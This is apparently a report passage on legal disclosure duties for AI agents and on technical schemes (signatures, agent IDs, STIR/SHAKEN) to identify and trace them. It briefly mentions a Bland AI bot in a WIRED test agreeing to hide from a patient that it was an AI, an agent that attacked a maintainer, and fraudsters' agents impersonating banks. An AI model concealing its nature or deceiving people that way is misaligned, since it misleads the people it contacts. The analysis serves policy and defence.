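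Prosecutors therefore have to do more than prove that a bot posed as a person. If a bot on a shop's website calls itself Emma and gives a customer accurate information about a set of tyres, it has misled him about what it is but probably hasn't deceived him about the content of the message. The law also defines "online" as on a public-facing website or app, which seems to leave out phone calls and private emails.

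A bill called AB 410 would have removed most of these limits. As amended in 2025, it covered any bot that communicates autonomously and that a reasonable person could take for human. These bots would have had to disclose at the start that they were bots and answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB410* (2025) lists no step after a referral to another committee that July.

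Maine's law is broader and simpler. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* requires a business that uses a chatbot or other computer technology with consumers to tell them clearly that they aren't dealing with a human, if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think they were. It doesn't require proof that the business meant to mislead anyone. The definition of a chatbot in the Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers "textual or aural communications", so it includes phone calls.

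Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a human. Most replies in the *RealityTest* survey included no such question, so they wouldn't have triggered this rule. Members of licensed professions must disclose their use of generative AI at the start of high-risk conversations, such as those about health or money.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Channel | Enforcement |
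|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | Any | National regulators and the EU's AI Office; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 1001 | Intent to mislead, for a sale or a vote | Not specified | Public websites and apps | No penalty of its own; the state's general law on unfair business practices |
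| Maine | A reasonable consumer might think the system is human | Not specified | Text and voice | Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk conversation | When asked, or at the start for professionals | Text, voice and video | State consumer-protection division; up to $2,500 per violation |

The disclosure laws in Maine and Utah protect consumers. A mechanic answering the phone at work isn't a consumer, so neither law seems to require a customer's AI agent to tell her that it's an AI. Both laws follow the traditional pattern, in which a company has the AI and a member of the public needs protection. But with a personal agent, the customer has the AI and a small business has to deal with it.

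Congress could override state laws like these. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Maine's businesses have to follow Maine's law unless Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority sets it aside.

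### Consent to an artificial voice

The most important American law for phone calls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, is older than any of these. It requires callers to have a person's consent before calling their cellphone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", except in emergencies or when the FCC has exempted the call. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they "save" their votes for the general election. The next month, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act.

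The ruling gave people a right to refuse AI calls but didn't require callers to disclose that they are using AI. If a driver agreed to automated calls when he bought tyres, the ruling doesn't stop the shop's AI agent from phoning him without saying it is an AI. FCC rules do require a call in an artificial voice to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for it. In a sense, the federal rules are the reverse of Maine's, since they require callers to disclose who is accountable but not whether the voice is human.

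The ruling has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act when people sue under it. A company could now argue that an AI that converses isn't using an "artificial voice" as Congress meant the term in 1991. That argument would be hard to win, because a synthetic voice is artificial in any ordinary sense.

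In August 2024, the FCC proposed to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them. The proposal would have filled the gap the ruling left, but it doesn't seem to have become a rule.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes an unusually strict California rule for automatically dialled calls. Before the message plays, a person with a natural voice must say who is calling, ask whether the recipient wants to hear the message and disclose any artificial voice in it. A company would therefore need a human for every call, which would remove most of the benefit of automation. But the rule is about prerecorded messages, so it may not apply to an AI agent that generates its sentences during the call, even though such an agent is harder to recognise as a machine than a recording is.

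### A request to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in calls to cellphones without prior consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group proposed, which already apply to non-commercial calls to landlines. Callers could phone each number at most three times in 30 days and would have to provide an automatic way to opt out. The conditions listed don't require callers to tell voters that they are talking to an AI.

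The Club for Growth argued that the present rules discourage political speech and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. It also pointed out that the FCC already exempts calls to cellphones about package deliveries. The distinction between landlines and cellphones does seem odd now that so many people have only a cellphone. But someone who ordered a package probably wants to know when it will arrive, whereas a voter may have had no dealings with the group calling.

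The limit of three calls applies to each caller separately. If 20 groups each used their full allowance, a voter would get 60 calls a month, or about two a day. People would stop picking up, so the groups, like the herders on the shared pasture, would together ruin what each of them depends on. The Club for Growth also hoped for more accurate polls, but pollsters' calls would go unanswered too.

Opponents were more worried about deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, warned that an AI system talking with a voter could make false promises about a candidate. The National Consumer Law Center warned about imitations of well-known voices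 (Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). Some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still have applied, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent.

The FCC asked for public comments on 4 September and accepted replies until 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. The Dispute Index still listed the request as pending on 20 October, and there has been no sign of a decision since.

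In 2024, the FCC was considering a requirement to disclose AI in political advertisements on radio and television. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the agency, complained that people would still be commenting on the proposal in September, when early voting starts in some states (Carr 2024). He also doubted that the FCC had any authority over the content of political advertising, whereas Congress expressly allowed it to make exemptions from the consent rule. But his point about timing applies at least as strongly to the Club for Growth's request.

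### Four callers

Suppose a tyre shop has an AI agent phone drivers to sell them winter tyres. In the EU, the agent must say at the start that it is an AI, and under the guidelines it should name the shop. In the United States, the shop needs a driver's written consent before its agent makes a sales call to his cellphone. In Maine, the agent must also tell the driver that it isn't human, but in Utah it can wait until the driver asks. California's SB 1001 probably doesn't apply because the shop is phoning.

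A consumer whose personal assistant phones a restaurant has no duty under Article 50, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company that provides the assistant must ensure that the person who answers is informed that the caller is an AI. In most of the United States, nothing seems to require this disclosure. The restaurant isn't a consumer, and the federal consent rule covers cellphones and residential lines but not an ordinary business landline. Google's caller announces itself anyway. If the restaurant's number is a cellphone, the caller may need consent, though Google could argue that a restaurant consents to calls about bookings by publishing its number.

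A foreign fraudster who has an AI agent pose as a bank's security department breaks nearly all of these laws as well as fraud laws, but fines do little to deter someone the authorities can't find. Article 50 might still hinder him if he used a commercial product, because the provider would have to build in the announcement and he would have to disable it. But he can build his own agent from free software. The EU rule applies to open-source AI systems but not to components such as downloadable models, whose developers can't control what he does with them.

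The hobbyist is a harder case. Suppose he has an agent email 500 novelists about his newsletter, much like the people who write to Robin Sloan. If he uses a ready-made agent and the newsletter earns him nothing, the provider has to make the agent disclose that it is an AI, and he has no duty of his own. Regular income from the newsletter would make his use professional, but the duty would still belong to the provider. If he builds the agent himself, he may have become the provider. The exemption for personal use covers only people who *use* AI systems, so an amateur programmer could have more legal duties than someone who pays for a finished product. If the hobbyist has nothing to sell, no American law in the table would clearly apply to his emails.

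The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh never hid that it was an AI, so a law requiring agents only to disclose that they are AIs would have changed nothing. Shambaugh needed to know who was behind the agent. The Commission's guidance on naming the principal addresses that problem, but the operator was a private person who wanted to stay anonymous and so had a strong reason to ignore it.

### Who has been punished so far?

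The best-known penalties involving AI callers have come from telephone law. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the imitation of Biden, $6 million, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. The fine was for "spoofed" calls, which showed recipients a false number, and not for failing to disclose that the voice was artificial. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. A jury acquitted him of criminal voter suppression.

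In May 2024, alongside the penalty for Kramer, the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for a phone company that had apparently failed to follow its rules against illegal robocalls (FCC's *Commissioner Gomez Approves Enforcement and National Security Proposals* (2024)). Penalizing phone companies may be a better way to reach the foreign fraudster, since his calls have to pass through a company that regulators can find.

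Deceptive calls can draw large penalties even without AI. Swenson recounts that Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman were fined about $5.1 million for 2020 calls that falsely warned people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest. Investigators could identify the people responsible in both that case and Kramer's.

There seems to be no public record of anyone paying a penalty under SB 1001, which took effect in 2019. Companies may be obeying it, or prosecutors may prefer other laws because violations are so hard to prove. Article 50 had applied for only four months by early December 2026, too short a time to judge how strictly regulators will enforce it. Regulators will depend partly on complaints, which anyone can make, but people who never realise that a caller was an AI won't complain.

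### Does the First Amendment protect a silent bot?

American lawmakers also have to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as to silence them. In a letter about AB 410, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that requiring all bots, not just deceptive ones, to disclose that they are bots serves no significant interest and is unconstitutional. People write a bot's code and often its words, so in the EFF's view a bot can be a person speaking through a program.

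The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought both points debatable. It replied that a disclosure rule does not restrict what a bot can talk about, and quoted a federal appeals court's 2018 remark that courts "routinely" uphold such requirements. It also argued that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human whenever they could reasonably be mistaken about it.

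The committee's other argument was that AI systems' words may not be anyone's protected speech. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has compared an AI's claim to free-speech rights to a toaster's, though he accepts that restricting what an AI says could violate a human's rights. In a 2024 case about how social media platforms moderate posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing only for herself, suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as a system makes more of the choices itself.

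That reasoning fits the AI Village's letter to Rob Pike, which no person had decided to send, but not an agent asking about brake pads, because the customer chose the question. Awkwardly, it would also give a campaign that carefully scripted a misleading caller a stronger claim to protection than a campaign that let the agent improvise.

The committee's first reply is better. "I'm an AI" is short and true, and it doesn't change the rest of the message. Requiring an agent to name its principal would be harder to defend in the United States when the message is political. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, and a campaigner could compare her agent's emails to those leaflets. The Commission's rule for agents would therefore face more trouble in an American court than Maine's does, although it addresses the more serious problem for someone in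 Shambaugh's position.

Concern about free speech may also explain why SB 1001 is so narrow. The same Assembly committee raised significant First Amendment objections to that bill in 2018, when most bots followed rules written by a programmer.

### How much would it cost to comply?

Making an agent announce itself is easy, since saying "This is an AI assistant calling for Ms Lopez" takes about three seconds, or less than 2% of a three-minute call. Making sure that it never claims to be human takes more work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2024 test by the magazine *WIRED* in which a customer-service bot from Bland AI was to call a patient named Jessica for a dermatology office. The bot readily agreed that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

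Developers have to test for such failures, and hiring people to do it is expensive. The committee expected automated testing to reduce the cost, and cited an MIT system that generates large numbers of prompts meant to make a chatbot misbehave. Large AI companies already do this kind of testing for other reasons, but hobbyists who build their own email agents do not. A rule they could satisfy with a fixed line at the top of each email would be much easier for them to follow than one requiring them to promise that their agents will never lie.

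For many companies, the larger cost of disclosure would be lost business, as in Luo and colleagues' sales calls. A company can fairly call that a burden, but those sales depended on customers not knowing something they evidently cared about. The objection is stronger when disclosure leaves both sides worse off, as in the games where people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot. Even then, a law that allowed agents not to disclose would rely on each agent's owner to judge when nondisclosure was in the other person's interest.

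## Can AI agents be identified and traced to someone responsible?

A mechanic who hears "I'm an AI calling for Ms Lopez" can't check whether it is true. She could if the caller had an agent identifier, a checkable label showing that a party is an AI agent and who is responsible for it. Engineers can already make these labels for agents that use websites, and some agents carry them, but an agent that phones a garage has nothing comparable. The telephone network has a system that authenticates callers' numbers, but many fraudsters get past it.

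An identifier could establish three separate things: whether the other party is an AI, whose agent it is, and what its principal has allowed it to do. Scott Shambaugh knew that an AI had attacked him but not who was running it. A tiler may know which customer's agent she is bargaining with but not that the customer told it to pay no more than $2,200.

### How a digital signature works

Most of the proposals rely on digital signatures. Whoever runs the agent creates two linked numbers, a public key that they publish and a private key that they keep secret. The private key turns a message into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message.

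In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the agent raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "5" on the way, the check would fail.

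Anyone can work out the private key in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor. Real systems also first reduce the whole message to one long number, so changing a single letter makes the signature invalid.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact message. To find out who that was, the recipient needs a trustworthy source that connects the key to a person or company.

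### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current draft for the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

Suppose Ms Lopez's agent requests a page from a garage's website to look up the price of brake pads. It adds three lines to the request. One contains the signature. Another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, which key was used to make it, and when it expires. The third gives the web address where the company running the agent publishes its public keys.

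The garage's website fetches the keys from that address, picks the right one and checks the signature. It can save the keys for later visits. If the agent comes back tomorrow from a different computer, the website will still recognise it, and can give it prices more quickly or block it for making too many requests. Without signatures, websites have to rely largely on the name a program gives, which any other program can copy, or on lists of internet addresses, which can pass from one user to another.

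Meunier and Major write that a valid signature shows nothing about who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its web address and set up another. If a thief copies an operator's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its list, but websites that saved the old list will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

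Ms Lopez appears nowhere in the exchange. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person and leave it to other standards to establish who sent the agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card on which an operator can state an agent's identity and purpose, but these are still the operator's own claims.

### Whose agent is it, and what may it do?

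*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs similar to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and past incidents. Each ID would belong to one "instance" of an AI system, roughly a single chat session or running agent. An ID for the model alone wouldn't be enough, because two agents that use the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions.

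An agent's ID would come with information such as safety documents, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that this one had created or that had created it. Signatures can show that nobody has altered an ID and that it belongs to the agent presenting it, but not that the information is right. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the safety document for the original.

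Chan and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates several others, perhaps using different companies' AI models, and each has to show its ID to a phone company before it can make calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. They concede that the police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, in which case the IDs would only save time.

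*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly proposes identifiers that connect an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company running it. Such an identifier might have given Shambaugh a company to contact while his attacker's operator stayed silent. But that operator had used several companies' models, so each company might have had only part of the record.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) tries to answer all three questions. The user creates a digital authorisation for a specific agent, and anyone the agent approaches can check it. People already do something similar when they let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. Ms Lopez's authorisation might allow her agent to collect quotes and book one brake repair before Friday. A garage's booking software could check this authorisation before reserving an hour for her.

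Authorisations can reveal too much in a negotiation. If a customer's agent showed the tiler a document allowing it to pay up to $2,200, she would know the most the customer would pay before she had named a price. Instead, a service that both sides trusted could confirm that the deal was within the agent's limit after they had agreed on a price. The service would have to confirm only completed deals, or the tiler could find the limit by trying one price after another.

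### Marking people instead of machines

Dishonest operators have no reason to label their agents, so another approach is to give people something that agents can't easily get. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, without revealing which person. A government or other issuer would check that an applicant was real and didn't already have a credential from it. The applicant could then use the credential to join a forum, which could stop her from opening a second account but couldn't link the first to her accounts elsewhere.

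Limiting each credential to one account would work best where the harm comes from one person running many accounts. If r/changemyview had set this limit, the University of Zurich researchers would have needed dozens of willing people. The limit would also make it harder to enrol a hundred imaginary people in an online survey.

However, a real person can let an agent write under her credential. Other members would know that a real person held the credential, but not whether she had written or even read the posts. Because the credential hides her name, it also does little to help them hold her responsible. The captive workers in scam compounds are real people too, and their bosses could force them to hand over their credentials.

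| Proposal | Is it an AI? | Whose is it? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | Yes | Usually the company running it; the user only in some cases | Not the main purpose |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | A specific user | Yes |
| Web Bot Auth | Shows that the request is automated | Gives a web address, not the user | No |
| Personhood credentials | Shows that a person holds the account | No, by design | No |

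### What is in use in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the schemes for identifying agents. It is still a draft, but programmers have built software that uses it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025. Seven of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index published stable details that websites could use to recognise them. According to Meunier and Major, most web requests still carry no signature.

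World, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, began issuing a personhood credential in 2023 to people who let it scan their irises.

NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Its examples include agents that manage staff calendars or write software, where the employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The project would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones a mechanic has to worry about.

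The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still described the project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's own page, was also still inviting comments that month. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that agents acting for consumers are harder to identify because many people give an agent their password, which makes the agent look like the customer to a website. People will keep doing this unless the secure method is also easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale, and too little has happened since to change that.

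### Three grades of telephone call

The American telephone network is the closest thing to a large test. Congress passed a law in 2019 to speed up caller ID authentication, and phone companies have been introducing the technology for about five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026).

The system is called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing the caller's number, the company's own name and a grade, which the industry calls a level of attestation. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the grades.

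| Level | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, as with many calls from abroad | No |

A garage that returns a customer's call from its own number should get an A-level attestation, and so should an AI agent calling from a number its operator has properly rented. The record doesn't show whether a human or a machine is speaking, and it often doesn't identify the caller to the recipient, as the FCC acknowledged in October 2025.

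*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature that month, the highest share TransNexus had seen. But TransNexus sells call-authentication software and counts only calls to phone companies that use it. The share is higher for calls between the largest phone companies. TNS (2025), which also sells such services, put it at 84% in the first half of 2025.

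Many calls arrive unsigned partly because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls using internet technology. A call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that eight organisations raised this problem with the FCC.

### Why robocalls get good grades

The grades do carry some information. TransNexus identified 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But many more calls get an A. Out of every 1,000 calls, about 338 had an A, 57 a B and 80 a C, which works out at roughly five, two and six robocalls. On these figures, about 39% of the graded robocalls had the best possible grade. (The three groups add up to less than 54.8% of calls, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.)

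The FCC's best-known example is Lingo Telecom, which gave an A to 3,978 of the calls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

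One problem is that phone companies grade their own customers' calls and earn money by carrying them. Even a careful company may not know enough to grade a call correctly, because its customer may have got the number from somebody else or may be a reseller whose own customers the company doesn't know.

The FCC gives two different explanations for the wrong grades. It first calls unclear rules the primary cause, then says the main cause is bad phone companies. Clearer rules will help companies that make honest mistakes, but the bad ones have to be removed from the network. There may not be many of them, since one analysis the FCC cites traced 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 companies, while the FCC's database lists 10,872.

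In May 2026, the FCC proposed rules to address both problems. Phone companies would have to make specific checks on any company whose calls they accept, and could no longer give an A based on a general assurance like the one Lingo received.

### A real name and a dishonest caller

Accurate grades would make it harder to fake a bank's number, but they wouldn't make callers honest. Dun & Bradstreet's customers knew exactly who was calling them. A fraudster can also register a company, rent a number in its name and correctly receive an A grade. Sender authentication for email has the same weakness.

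Identifying callers encourages good faith only if those who misbehave have something to lose. How much they lose depends on how much a new identity costs and how quickly others act against the old one. Suppose a fraudster pays $50 for a new identity. If he can make 5,000 calls before phone companies block it, the identity costs him one cent per call. If they block it after 50 calls, it costs him a dollar per call, and if he earns $10 from each answered call, he needs one person in ten to answer to cover that cost.

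Blocking callers quickly therefore matters at least as much as strong cryptography. The FCC has asked whether ten working days is long enough for the body that oversees call signing to review evidence against a company and act on it. A fair review may well need that long, but an automated caller could make many calls in the meantime.

### Who would refuse a label, and who couldn't get one?

Fraudsters won't volunteer to label their agents, so Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that services such as phone companies could require IDs, especially where agents contact people or move large sums of money. They acknowledge that this would be harder for services that also deal with people and ordinary software than for those that deal only with agents. For example, a garage could require IDs in a booking system built for agents, but not on its phone line.

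A phone company could instead limit how many calls anyone without an ID can make. Few people would notice a limit of 50 a day, but it would constrain an agent trying to make 5,000. Chan and colleagues prefer limits like this to shutting out everything without an ID.

Fraudsters could also borrow or steal credentials. People may hesitate to lend theirs if the borrower could ruin the credential's reputation, but someone short of money might accept the risk. If a thief's agent commits fraud with a stolen ID, the ID's owner could be falsely accused. For this reason, Chan and colleagues don't want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

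Anonymity is harder to protect. An ID without a name can still reveal who somebody is if a company records everywhere the agent goes and when. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different people different parts of an ID. Ten garages might see only a number and the name of the company running Ms Lopez's agent, while the company would keep her name and give it to police who had a warrant. This seems fair when the agent is shopping for brake pads, but it offers much less protection to a dissident whose own government can demand the company's records.

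Whoever issues or checks identifiers also gains power over who can reach whom. In STIR/SHAKEN, one body sets the conditions for signing calls, and 11 organisations issue the certificates. Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a web address publish keys without such permission, but each website still decides which signed agents to treat favourably. If most websites leave that decision to Cloudflare or a few similar companies, those companies could shut a new agent out of much of the web even if its signature is valid.

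*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that people can generate with cryptography, without a central provider. Anyone could get one, but without a check on who was behind it. For example, a garage could recognise an agent that had called the week before, but would have to judge it on what happened then.

Some honest people would struggle to get good credentials. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for calls by Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C rating and that phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam. A refugee without papers could have similar trouble proving he is a person. People who run their own agents might also have to switch to a large company's product. Chan and colleagues suggest making IDs for these agents as easy to get as website security certificates, which the service Let's Encrypt issues automatically.

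### When only a few honest callers are unmarked

Meunier and Major argue that a website's owner can't infer anything from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is automated. This is sensible while most requests are unsigned, but it will become less true if nearly every honest agent operator starts signing.

In the earlier example, a mechanic had 100 callers, of whom 60 were people, 30 were honest agents and 10 were fraudulent agents. When only the honest agents carried a label, 14% of unlabelled callers were fraudulent. If 50 of the 60 people also get credentials, the callers with neither a label nor a credential are 10 honest people and 10 fraudulent agents, so half are fraudulent. If eight more people get credentials, 10 of the remaining 12 are fraudulent.

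In the first threshold example, answering was worthwhile only if more than 20% of contacts were genuine, so with those stakes the recipient should now ignore unmarked callers. The last two honest people without credentials would have all their calls go unanswered, although they had done nothing differently. Each person who got a credential made things slightly worse for those without one and gave them more reason to get one too. A voluntary credential could therefore become compulsory in practice. This would shut out the refugee who couldn't apply, though it might only inconvenience someone who hadn't bothered to.

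The danger is smaller where a false call does little harm. A false enquiry about brake pads wastes so little of the mechanic's time that she should still answer unmarked callers even if only two in 12 are honest. She has much better reason to demand proof of identity when somebody asks her to send a supplier's payment to a new bank account. If recipients ask for credentials only when a false request could do serious harm, most strangers can still reach them without any.
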